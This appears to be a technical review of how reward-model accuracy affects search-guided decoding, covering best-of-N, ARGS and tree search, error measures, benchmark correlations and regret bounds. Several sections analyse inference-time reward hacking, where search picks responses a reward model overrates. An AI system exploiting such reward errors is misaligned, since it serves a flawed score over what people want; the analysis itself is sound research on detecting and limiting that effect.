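# How reward model accuracy affects search-guided decoding for language model alignment

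## Reward models and the search methods that use them

Search-guided decoding is a family of methods for aligning a large language model, or bringing its output closer to what people want, without changing its weights. A frozen language model (the base model) proposes pieces of text, a second model scores them, and a search procedure keeps the pieces that score well. The more common approach changes the weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements of model answers, fit a scoring model to those judgements and then retrain the language model to earn high scores. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that a retrained model is efficient to run but offers little room to change the reward afterwards, whereas a decoding-time add-on stays configurable. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian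 Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case based on the expense of retraining, which developers may have to repeat for each application, user population or change in safety requirements.

The weakness of search-guided decoding is that the reward model's score only approximates what people want, so errors in the score misdirect the search.

### Next-token generation

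A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. The decoding procedure picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Write x for the prompt, y for a response of T tokens and sₜ for its prefix, the first t tokens. The base model's probability for the whole response is then a product of next-token probabilities:

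p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, s₁) · … · p(y_T | x, s_T₋₁)

Decoding procedures differ in how they choose the next token. Sampling draws it at random according to the model's probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. As Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, greedy decoding may not find the most probable complete response, because the most probable first token may not begin the most probable sequence. This problem is worse when the aim is a good response and not merely a probable one.

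### The outcome reward model

Base-model probability is a poor measure of quality, so alignment methods use a separate one. As Welleck and colleagues describe, nobody can write down what a user would find acceptable, so a reward function stands in for it, and a learned scorer stands in for the reward function. The true reward is the quality one actually wants, and the reward model is the learned scorer, a function r(x, y) that returns a single number for a prompt x and a response y.

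Its training data are usually comparisons. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, y⁺, against the worse one, y⁻. To turn such choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as follows: the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This equals σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of two points means a preference about 88% of the time. Training then minimises the loss

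L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where E is the average over the collected pairs. In words: take the gap between the two scores, convert it into the probability of the choice that the annotator really made, and penalise the model by the negative logarithm of that probability. A two-point gap in the right direction costs 0.13, no gap costs 0.69, and a two-point gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13.

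The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt therefore changes neither the loss nor, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, the optimal policy for those scores. A reward model's errors do harm only when they differ between responses to the same prompt.

A reward model is often a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number instead of next-token logits. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) built theirs from LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They trained it on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 112,000 training examples, in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The model ranked 74.58% of the validation pairs the same way the annotators did. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) calls a model that evaluates a response as a whole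 an outcome reward model, and one that evaluates intermediate steps a process reward model. HH-RLHF compares whole responses, so a model trained on it in the ordinary way is an outcome reward model.

### The target

One could simply look for the response with the highest reward. Hardly anyone recommends this without some restraint, because the scores are reliable only for text of the kind on which the reward model was fitted. The usual aim is a compromise. Among all ways q of distributing probability over responses, find the one that maximises

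E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

with y drawn from q. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) over responses drawn from q; it is zero when q and the base model agree and grows as they part. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

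RLHF pursues this objective by gradient descent on the weights, but the solution has a closed form:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The reward-tilted distribution multiplies each response's base probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, whatever its reward. Much of the theory of search-guided decoding uses this distribution as the standard target.

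The parameter β controls how close the target distribution stays to the base model. With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to the others, by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. When β is very large, the target is almost the same as the base model, and as β shrinks towards zero, the target puts all its weight on the top-scoring response. A response that the reward model scores one point too high gets the same multiplier as a response that is one point better.

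### The value of a prefix

The target distribution is hard to sample from directly because Z(x) sums over every possible response, far too many to list. One exact method draws complete responses from the base model and accepts each with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, note that its running time grows with the largest ratio between a response's target probability and its base probability. For a response of H tokens, this ratio can reach 2^H even if no single token's probability more than doubles. Steering generation token by token avoids this exponential running time if one knows how promising each prefix is.

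The right measure of promise is the value of the prefix:

V(x, sₜ) = E[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ], with y a completion of sₜ by the base model

The value of a prefix is the average exponentiated reward over all the ways the base model might complete the response, weighted by their probability. The decoding rule multiplies each next-token probability by the value of the prefix that token would create, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

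Why this samples exactly from the target takes two steps. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, so the rescaling factor at each step is simply the value of the current prefix. The rule therefore gives token yₜ the probability

p(yₜ | x, sₜ₋₁) · V(x, sₜ) / V(x, sₜ₋₁)

Multiplying these probabilities along the whole response cancels every intermediate value, because each appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. The product is p(y | x) exp(r/β) / Z(x), which is the target distribution. Here exp(r/β) is the value of the complete response and Z(x) is the value of the empty prefix.

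A small case shows what the exponential does. Let β = 1, and suppose the base model gives tokens A and B equal probability. After A the response earns reward 2 or 0, with equal chance. After B it always earns 1. The mean reward is 1 either way. The values differ:

V(A) = (e² + e⁰)/2 ≈ 4.19

V(B) = e¹ ≈ 2.72

so the exact rule picks A with probability 4.19/(4.19 + 2.72), about 61%. The preference makes sense because there is a second choice to come. After A, the same rule steers towards the good ending about 88% of the time, so a token that leaves room for a very good ending is worth more than its average suggests. Over both steps the mean reward comes to about 1.46. If a rule based on mean rewards made the first choice, leaving A and B at 50% each, it would be about 1.38. With β = 0.5 the share of A rises to 79%; with β = 4 it falls to 51%.

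Much of the literature, including Mudgal and colleagues, uses "value" for the plain mean of the reward. Mudgal and colleagues' token-level rule multiplies base probabilities by the exponential of this mean. The rule is optimal for a token-by-token objective, in which the base model takes over after the next token. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be far from optimal for the full objective. In the paper's counterexample, the left branch always yields a reward of 0.1, while the right branch yields 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so the left has the higher mean (0.1 against 0.05). If the base model is equally likely to take either branch and β = 0.1, the mean-based rule chooses the left branch about 62% of the time and the exact rule chooses it less than 1% of the time.

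The difference looks smaller on real tasks. Zhou and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition math problems. With one sample per problem, the base model solved 43.9%, compared with 45.3% when guided by mean reward and 46.7% when guided by their estimate of the exact value. The two guided versions differed more in their KL divergence from the base model, which was 26.8 with mean reward and 8.69 with the estimated exact value. The definition of value may not explain all of these differences, since their method also uses a different training loss and gathers data differently from the earlier one.

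Exact values are rarely available because computing one means averaging over every continuation, which Rohatgi and colleagues call typically intractable. Practical systems instead use a learned estimate or a score that is easier to compute. The common search methods differ in what they score and how soon they act on the score.

### Four families of search

Best-of-N is the simplest of these methods. The base model writes N complete responses independently, the reward model scores each one, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. The method needs no prefix values, and the reward model scores finished text, as it did in training. Computation grows in proportion to N, which Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, name as the method's main drawback, along with the wait for all N responses to finish. Increasing N has the same kind of effect as decreasing β, pulling the output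 more strongly towards high scores. For the resulting KL divergence, Mudgal and colleagues use the known bound log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16.

Token-level guidance makes a choice at every token. ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, is an early method of this type and a useful one to know, because its rule is so plain. At each step the procedure takes the k tokens that the base model rates most probable, appends each in turn to the prefix, and computes

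score(v) = LM(v | prefix) + w · r(prefix + v)

where LM is the base model's own score for token v, r is the reward model and w is a weight. The greedy version keeps the token with the highest score; the stochastic version samples, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. With w = 0 this is ordinary decoding. Khanov and colleagues used k = 10 and w = 1.5 for LLaMA-7B and allowed up to 128 new tokens, which comes to as many as 1,280 scored prefixes for one response. On HH-RLHF prompts the average reward rose 19.56% over greedy decoding. The same reward model did the steering and the measuring, however, so the more telling figure is that GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the guided response or called a tie in 64.33% of comparisons. Average reward climbed with w only up to a point and then fell.

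If LM is the logarithm of the token's probability, as in Chittepu and colleagues' general form, the exact rule would add log V where ARGS adds w · r. ARGS therefore scores a partial answer with an outcome reward model trained on complete ones. Later methods mostly keep the form but replace the score. Chittepu and colleagues note that token-level methods in general do not match the target's exact next-token probabilities, since these require a sum over all possible continuations.

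Segment-level search extends the response by several tokens at a time. In the blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues, the base model writes K alternative continuations of M tokens each, a learned scorer rates each resulting prefix, and the procedure keeps the best. It repeats this until the chosen block ends the response. If M covers the whole response, this is best-of-N. With smaller blocks, the procedure makes more choices, each based on less evidence, but it produces the first text sooner and needs fewer candidates for the same effect. In their experiments with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, blockwise search matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates.

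Tree search keeps several prefixes at once, extends each in more than one way, scores the new prefixes and prunes those that score poorly. A prefix that currently ranks second can therefore still lead to the final response, as long as it isn't pruned. Beam search keeps a fixed number of prefixes each round. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general procedure that nearly covers the other families of search methods too. At each step, it generates N candidate segments, keeps the k with the highest reward and appends them to their prefixes, where a segment may be a token, a chunk, a sentence or a full response. Qiu and colleagues treat best-of-N as the limiting case of a tree with two layers. Their method branches more often from promising prefixes, and it takes its scores from a preference-tuned language model because they found that ordinary reward models often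 fail to predict the final score from a partial response.

All of these procedures use the reward model under conditions that differ from those of its training. The annotators compared responses that had not been selected by searching against that reward model. Search returns a response because it scored high, so that response is more likely than an ordinary sample to be overrated. Methods other than best-of-N also base their decisions on scores of unfinished responses. Zhou and colleagues raise the same concern about learned values, since an estimator that is accurate on the base model's own text is not guaranteed to be accurate on text generated under its guidance. These differences raise the question of how accurate scores must be on selected and unfinished text before searching with them improves the response.

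## Measuring how accurate a reward model is

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy as one number, such as the percentage of validation pairs it orders correctly (74.58% for the ARGS reward model). Theoretical work on search uses several other measures, and two reward models with the same value on any one of these measures can lead a search to different responses. The right measure depends on how the search uses the scores. Best-of-N uses only their order, but token-level guidance combines each score with the base model's probability, so the gaps between scores also matter.

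### Four measures of error

Pairwise accuracy is the simplest measure. Take n prompts, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and count how often the reward model agrees:

pairwise accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[ r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) > r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

The bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so random guessing scores about 50%. The size of the margin doesn't matter, and a mistake between two poor responses counts as much as one between two excellent ones. Accuracy also depends on who chose the pairs. Easy pairs raise it, and labels on which experts disagree limit how high it can go. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test set of psychological counselling replies and asked three licensed practitioners to check 200 pairs. The practitioners agreed with the labels on 86%, 92% and 94% of the pairs, so a reward model that scored 90% on them would do about as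 well as a practitioner.

Mean squared error concerns the scores themselves. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define it for a prompt x as

MSE(x) = E[ ( r(x, y) − r*(x, y) )² ], with y drawn from the base model

where r* is the true reward. The average runs over the base model's own responses, which are the ones best-of-N has to choose from. Responses that the base model rarely writes therefore hardly affect it. Squaring also removes the sign of an error. Overrating a bad response costs as much as underrating a good one, although search is far more likely to return the overrated one. Huang and colleagues concede that this may not be the tightest measure of reward error, and they defend it as arguably the most common.

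Squared error also changes with the units of the score. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A reward model that scores them 10, 20 and 30 has a mean squared error of 378, even though it gives the best response the highest score. If another model scores them 1, 2.6 and 2.5, its error is only about 0.2, but the second-best response gets the highest score. Adding a constant to every score also changes the squared error, though it doesn't change the training loss. For example, adding ten points to every score of a perfect reward model raises its squared error from 0 to 100 without changing which response is chosen.

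Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to squared error partly on these grounds. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) Their alternative is the pairwise win-rate error. For two responses y and y′, let φ(r) be 1 if r scores y higher, ½ if the scores tie and 0 if r scores y lower. The error is then

E[ |φ(r) − φ(r*)| ], with y and y′ drawn independently from the base model

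A reversed order counts as an error of 1, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as ½. Without ties, the measure is the share of wrongly ordered pairs among the base model's own responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tended to produce ties when asked to rate responses one at a time from 1 to 10.

Win-rate error depends only on how rewards order the responses, so rescaling the rewards without changing that order does not affect it. Sriraman and Block also defend the measure by arguing that if annotators supply only comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists. However, the measure ignores how much better one response is than another. Suppose the base model writes a certain response once in a thousand samples, and the reward model ranks it at the top when it belongs at the bottom. This mistake adds about 0.002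 to the win-rate error whether the response is dull or dangerous. Sriraman and Block show that a small win-rate error therefore cannot guarantee a high average true reward. They judge search by how often its output beats an ordinary response from the base model, whereas Huang and colleagues judge it by average true reward. This difference largely explains why the two papers reach different verdicts on best-of-N. Someone who worries about rare but very bad outputs has reason to prefer a measure that accounts for the size of reward differences.

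These three measures concern complete responses. A method that follows the exact decoding rule needs an estimate V̂ of each prefix's value, and because the rule multiplies probabilities by values, the natural error is a ratio. The multiplicative error of an estimate is the smallest number κ for which

V(x, s)/κ ≤ V̂(x, s) ≤ κ · V(x, s)

holds at every prefix s. A perfect estimate has κ = 1. In the earlier example, token A led to a prefix of value 4.19 and token B to one of value 2.72, so the exact rule chose A 61% of the time. If the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5 at A and too high by the same factor at B, the share of A drops to 41%. If it is too high by a factor of 1.5 at both, the share stays at 61%, because rescaling the probabilities cancels the common factor. Yet κ is 1.5 in either case. The number also comes from the single worst prefix, however rarely the search reaches it.

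Multiplicative error is a demanding standard when β is small, because the value is an average of exp(r/β). An error of half a point in the reward of a finished response changes exp(r/β) by a factor of about 1.65 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 0.1.

### One mistake among ten responses

Suppose a base model writes ten responses to a prompt, with true rewards from 10 for the best down to 1 for the worst. One reward model gives every response its true reward, except that it swaps the scores of the worst two. Another swaps only the scores of the best two. Each orders 44 of the 45 possible pairs correctly, an accuracy of 97.8%. Best-of-10 returns the best response with the first reward model but the second best with the other.

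The other measures do not distinguish these reward models either, because in this example none of them depends on where in the ranking a mistake falls. Both models have a mean squared error of 0.2, since each makes two errors of one point across ten responses. If the base model writes the ten responses with equal probability, both have a win-rate error of 0.02. If each complete response is treated as a prefix with value exp(r/β), both have a multiplicative error of about 2.7 at β = 1.

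The position of a mistake matters more as the search gets larger. With two candidates picked at random from the ten, either reward model makes the wrong choice once in 45 times. With five candidates, the mistake at the bottom is harmless because at least three of the five rank above it. The mistake at the top leads to a wrong choice whenever both of the best responses are among the candidates, which happens 22% of the time with five candidates and always with all ten. Pairwise accuracy therefore predicts best-of-2 performance exactly, but predicts best-of-N performance less well as N grows.

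Rankings with larger mistakes can reverse the relation altogether:

| How the reward model ranks the ten responses | Pairs in the right order | Best-of-10 returns |
|---|---|---|
| Worst two exchanged | 44 of 45 | the best response |
| Best two exchanged | 44 of 45 | the second best |
| Worst response on top, the rest in order | 36 of 45 | the worst response |
| Best response on top, the rest in reverse | 9 of 45 | the best response |

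In this example, the reward model with 80% accuracy selects the worst response, while the one with 20% accuracy selects the best. Real reward models don't err so neatly, but reward hacking exploits this kind of error, where one response is badly overrated and the other scores are sound. The harm also depends on how much the responses differ in true quality, so swapping the best two would do almost no harm if they were almost equally good.

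### Benchmark scores and best-of-N results

Outside such examples, nobody has the true reward to compare with, so developers test reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with responses labelled as better or worse. They hope that a high benchmark score predicts good results in search.

RewardBench 2, from a group led by the Allen Institute for AI, contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic (Focus) and questions with several right answers (Ties). In every domain but Ties, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. This resembles best-of-N more closely than a pairwise test does, because one overrated bad response is enough to fail an item. A reward model that ranked the good response above each bad one 90% of the time, independently, would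 rank it above all three only 73% of the time.

To test whether the benchmark score predicts search results, Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven tasks. The base model was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open eight-billion-parameter model trained on example answers but not on preferences. The tasks covered school and competition mathematics, coding, factual questions, difficult reasoning, instruction following and open-ended requests. Average benchmark score and average task performance had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line.

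The link between benchmark scores and task results varied by benchmark domain. Factuality scores were the best predictor overall, and mathematics scores were especially informative about mathematics and coding tasks. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive. Results on instruction following (IFEval) and factual questions about entities (PopQA) were harder to predict from the benchmark, but they were also less correlated with results on the other tasks.

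This correlation is partly a result of the choice of base model. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but dropped them because too many of the 16 candidates were already correct. With those models, the choice of reward model made little measurable difference, and even the results on different tasks stopped correlating with each other. Dropping them was a reasonable way to get a clear signal, but the 0.87 correlation was measured with a base model whose answers to the same prompt vary considerably in quality, and it may not hold for one that usually answers well.

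### Reward models trained on other models' responses

Malik and colleagues publish individual scores for 17 reward models they trained, which show how the source of the training data affects a reward model's score. Most of the 17 learned from the Tulu preference mix, about 270,000 comparisons that include responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, the base model in the best-of-16 test. Two learned only from the Skywork mix, 80,000 comparisons selected from existing public datasets.

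Those two scored about 67 and 66 on RewardBench 2 but reached only 50.0 and 49.2 in best-of-16. Two other reward models had the same starting model, learning rate and number of training passes as the lower-scoring one, but were trained on the Tulu mix. They scored lower on the benchmark (60.0 and 58.9) but higher in search (53.6 and 53.0). The two mixes also differ in size, prompts and annotators, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the responses.

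Across all 17 reward models, the published benchmark and best-of-16 scores have a correlation of 0.91. Three of the 17 are deliberately bad because they were trained on reversed labels. Without them the correlation falls to 0.65, and also removing the two Skywork-only models raises it to 0.86. A few very low points can dominate a Pearson correlation, and here they hid a disagreement among the reward models that a developer might consider using.

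Using a different starting model did not cause the same harm. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the Tulu mix in their training data, had the best search results of the 17, between 54.7 and 56.4. But when Malik and colleagues used the same three to retrain Tulu 3 8B SFT by reinforcement learning, the retrained models scored only 54.5 to 56.4 on a different set of nine tasks, compared with about 60 for most reward models built on Tulu. This may be because best-of-16 only chooses among ordinary samples from the base model, while retraining can move the model towards text on which the reward model is unreliable.

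In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text written by the model they were trained from. This bias can distort results on a benchmark that mixes responses from many models, such as RewardBench 2, which uses 20. In best-of-N search, by contrast, all candidates come from one base model, so a bonus that every candidate receives cancels out.

### A much weaker correlation

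*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower figures. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from users with known interests. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two sound answers, one that meets the user's personal criteria and one that deliberately avoids them. The benchmark score is a reward model's pairwise accuracy on these answers.

In the search test, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote 16 candidate answers to each question about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, or society and culture. Six reward models each picked one answer, and the much larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged the picks against the personal criteria. Ma and colleagues then used a Spearman correlation to compare the reward models' rank order on a benchmark with their rank order in the search test. The correlation was 0.26 for their own benchmark and 0.09 for each of two earlier personalised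 benchmarks, which draw on the Chatbot Arena and PRISM collections of human preferences.

Six reward models are too few to support much of a conclusion. With six items, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and removing just InternLM2-1.8B would raise the correlation from 0.26 to 0.70. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings on the grounds that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per domain. That makes each accuracy precise, but it does not make up for the small number of reward models. Their conclusion that the benchmark faithfully predicts search results goes beyond this evidence, although the benchmark did correctly identify the best-performing reward model.

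InternLM2-1.8B ordered only 49% to 59% of the benchmark pairs correctly, depending on the domain, which is little better than guessing, yet it came second of the six reward models in best-of-16. The benchmark pairs are polished answers from a large model, while the best-of-16 candidates came from a very small one, and a reward model may well be better at ranking rough answers than polished ones. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since this is only one case.

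The gap between 0.87 and 0.26 is weak evidence about personalisation itself. RewardBench 2's figure of 0.87 covers 113 reward models of widely varying quality and averages over seven tasks, most of which have checkable answers. The figure of 0.26 covers six reward models and a single kind of task, in which success means meeting one person's criteria. The base models also differ greatly in size, and the two correlations are different statistics.

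Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that a benchmark's subject matters in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They built a benchmark of 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures and ran best-of-16 with 20 reward models and several base models on three multilingual tasks about cultural knowledge. Scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with the search results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the general-purpose RewardBench into other languages, correlated only weakly. Both comparisons used the same reward models and candidates, so the difference must come from the benchmarks, most likely because M-RewardBench mostly does not test cultural knowledge.

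### Top-rank accuracy and score spread

The ten-response example suggests that accuracy among the best responses should predict search results better than accuracy over all pairs. Malik and colleagues report scores on several benchmarks for the same reward models, which allows a rough check. Across 14 models, excluding three deliberately bad ones, best-of-16 results correlate at 0.43 with scores on the original RewardBench, which tests models on pairs, and at 0.65 with scores on RewardBench 2, which tests them on choosing one response from four. The higher correlation with RewardBench 2 fits the prediction so far.

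But the human-preference part of another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, also tests pairs, and its scores correlate with the search results at 0.88. It consists of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The two Skywork-only reward models scored lower than most of the others on this benchmark, in line with their search results, but not on either version of RewardBench. With 14 reward models, differences in correlation of this size could be partly chance, but they suggest that the choice of prompts and responses can matter more than whether a test uses pairs or sets of four. None of these benchmarks measures accuracy among the highest-scoring of many samples from one base model, which is what best-of-16 depends on.

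Score spread, meaning how widely a reward model separates responses to the same prompt, is distinct from accuracy. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Noam Razin and colleagues that score variance, as well as accuracy, affects how well a reward model works in RLHF. Spread cannot matter in the same way for best-of-N, because multiplying every score by ten widens the spread without changing which response is chosen. However, the size of the gaps between good and bad responses relative to the reward model's own errors can matter. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests something similar. Part of its score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. The Ties score was one of the weaker predictors of best-of-16 results, though Malik and colleagues attribute this to the seven tasks, which do not require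 that skill.

Token-level guidance is more sensitive to the spread of the rewards. In ARGS, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the weight w, and the average reward falls once w is too large. A reward model that orders every response correctly can therefore still steer decoding too strongly or too weakly if w doesn't suit the scale of its rewards.

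## How picking the top-scored response magnifies reward errors

In the ten-response example, one badly overrated response was enough to make best-of-10 fail. When the candidates are sampled randomly from a base model, the risk of this grows with N. If the reward model scores one kind of response highest, that kind wins whenever it is among the candidates, and a larger N makes it more likely to be there.

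### A rare error in a large search

Suppose that 0.1% of a base model's responses to some prompt are bad, yet the reward model scores them above everything else. It ranks all the other responses correctly. Two responses drawn at random can be in the wrong order only if at least one of them is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%. The pairwise accuracy on the base model's own responses is thus at least 99.8%. Best-of-N returns a bad response whenever the N candidates include one, and the probability of that is

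1 − 0.999^N

This is about 1% for N = 10 and 63% for N = 1,000.

The effect on quality also depends on the ordinary responses. If their true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of N ordinary responses has an average true reward of N/(N + 1). If a bad response has a true reward of 0 but a score of 1, best-of-N gets that average only when none of the N responses is bad, which has probability 0.999^N. The mean true reward of best-of-N is therefore 0.999^N · N/(N + 1).

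| N | Chance that a bad response wins | Mean score of the winner | Mean true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As the number of candidates N grows, the selected response's score keeps rising, but its average true reward peaks at N = 31 and then falls, which is reward hacking. At N = 1,000, the selected response is worse on average than a single unselected sample. The peak comes where the gain from one more candidate, roughly 1/N², drops below the 0.1% risk that the candidate is bad. The best N is about one over the square root of the share of bad responses, so making bad responses a hundred times rarer raises it only tenfold, to about 316.

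*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares picking the top-scored response to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid tends to come from someone who estimated too high, a problem that gets worse with more bidders.

Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any response by at most N, because it can return only a response that is among the N draws. The example comes close to this limit when N is small. At N = 10, the bad responses are almost exactly ten times as common in the output as in the base model's own text.

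### Coverage and the lower bound

In the example, we know how often errors occur and how large they are. Huang and colleagues ask what one can guarantee knowing only the mean squared error (MSE). They compare a method's output with a target distribution q, which can be any better distribution over responses to the prompt. The method's regret is the mean true reward of q minus the mean true reward of the method's output.

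The guarantee also depends on coverage, that is, on how readily the base model p writes the responses that q favours. Huang and colleagues measure it by the coefficient

C = E[ q(y | x) / p(y | x) ], with y drawn from q

A high coefficient C means poor coverage. If q is the base model itself, C = 1. If q is the base model restricted to its correct answers, and the base model is right 5% of the time, each correct answer is 20 times as likely under q as under the base model, so C = 20.

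An algorithm in their framework may draw as many responses as it likes from the base model and look at each one's score and base-model probability, but it never sees a true reward. For every such algorithm there is some combination of reward model, true reward and target for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · MSE)

The bound arises because a small average error still allows large errors on a small share of responses. With an MSE of 0.01 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, a group of responses that makes up 4% of the base model's output could have true rewards 0.5 higher than their scores, because 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.01. A target that consists of this group has C = 25 (the theorem requires at least 16), and the bound puts the unavoidable regret at 0.125.

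In the proof, the reward model scores every response 0, so its scores can't show the algorithm which responses are better. If the algorithm moves far from the base model, the true reward may be one under which it should have stayed close, but if it stays close, a target further away may have a higher true reward. More computation doesn't help, because any extra samples also score 0.

This is a worst case. A particular reward model with the same MSE may do much better, for instance if its errors are equal for all responses and so cancel out.

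### Why an intermediate N is best

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound. Up to a constant factor, and once N is somewhat larger than C, the regret is at most

R · C · L / N + √(N · MSE)

where R is the largest possible reward and L is a logarithmic factor, log(R/√MSE).

The term with N in the denominator is the loss from not finding good responses. When the base model is right 5% of the time, ten candidates include no correct answer in 60% of cases, but a hundred candidates almost always include one. Best-of-N picks the candidate that the reward model scores highest, so its score is at least as high as that of any other method of choosing from the same candidates, including one that imitates the target q. Imitation fails only where q gives responses so much more probability than p does that N samples are too few, and C limits how often that happens.

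The other term is the loss from picking responses that the reward model overrates. Under the base model, the typical error is √MSE. Best-of-N multiplies each response's probability by at most N, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error rises to at most √(N · MSE).

With A for R · C · L, the bound becomes A/N + √MSE · √N. As N grows, the left part falls quickly and then flattens, while the right part keeps rising. Their sum is smallest where the slopes cancel:

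A/N² = √MSE / (2√N), which gives N = (2A/√MSE)^(2/3)

At this N, the regret is at most of order (R · C · L · MSE)^(1/3). Ignoring the logarithm, reducing the MSE by a factor of 1,000 raises the best N only tenfold and cuts the guaranteed regret tenfold. The lower bound on regret for all algorithms falls by a factor of about 32, so best-of-N's guaranteed regret becomes a larger multiple of that bound as reward models improve.

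Huang and colleagues show that a better proof could not close this gap. For every sufficiently large N, they construct a case with good coverage in which the regret of best-of-N is at least of order √(N · MSE), ignoring logarithmic factors. The construction puts the reward errors on responses so improbable that they appear only when N is large.

A simpler case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose one response in N is overrated by √(N · MSE), enough to put it on top, and all other scores are right. The mean squared error then equals the given MSE, and an overrated response is picked about 63% of the time. With an MSE of 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is the example in the table, where one response in a thousand is overrated by one point. With N = 10, the most harmful arrangement is instead one response in ten overrated by 0.1.

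The harmful case changes with N, so the theorem does not imply that a particular reward model's regret grows with √N. In the table, the harm from bad responses at first grows in proportion to N, then levels off once one of them is nearly always selected. The theorem does rule out a safe general recipe for choosing N. Huang and colleagues also prove that for every N, some case with good coverage leaves best-of-N with a regret of order MSE^(1/3). Even a developer who knew both the coverage and the MSE could not choose an N that reaches the lower bound in every case.

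Best-of-N does better under a stricter kind of coverage, which uses C_max, the largest ratio between q and p over all responses, instead of the average ratio C. With N of about C_max · L, the regret is at most of order √(C_max · MSE · L), which depends on the MSE in the same way as the lower bound.

The two coefficients can differ greatly. Suppose the target gives 99.9% of its probability to responses that the base model writes half the time, and 0.1% to a response that the base model writes once in a million. Then C is about 3 and C_max is 1,000. But the coefficients are equal when answers are either right or wrong and the target is the base model restricted to its right answers, because every ratio is then the same. Most of the experiments described below use mathematics problems with checkable answers, which fit this case.

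### The same question measured by win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a kinder verdict on best-of-N, judging it by how often its output beats an ordinary response (the win rate). Regret is now the gap in win rate between the target and the method, and ε is the reward model's pairwise win-rate error. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N has a regret of at most

N · ε · L + E_M(q ‖ p), with L = log(1/ε) and M = N/L

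E_M is the part of the target's probability that lies above M times the base model's probability. For the target whose ratio is 20 everywhere, E₁₀ is 0.5 and E₂₀ is zero. E_M falls as N grows, because a larger search can reproduce more of the target. But N · ε · L rises, because the reward model's mistakes become more common among the top-scored responses.

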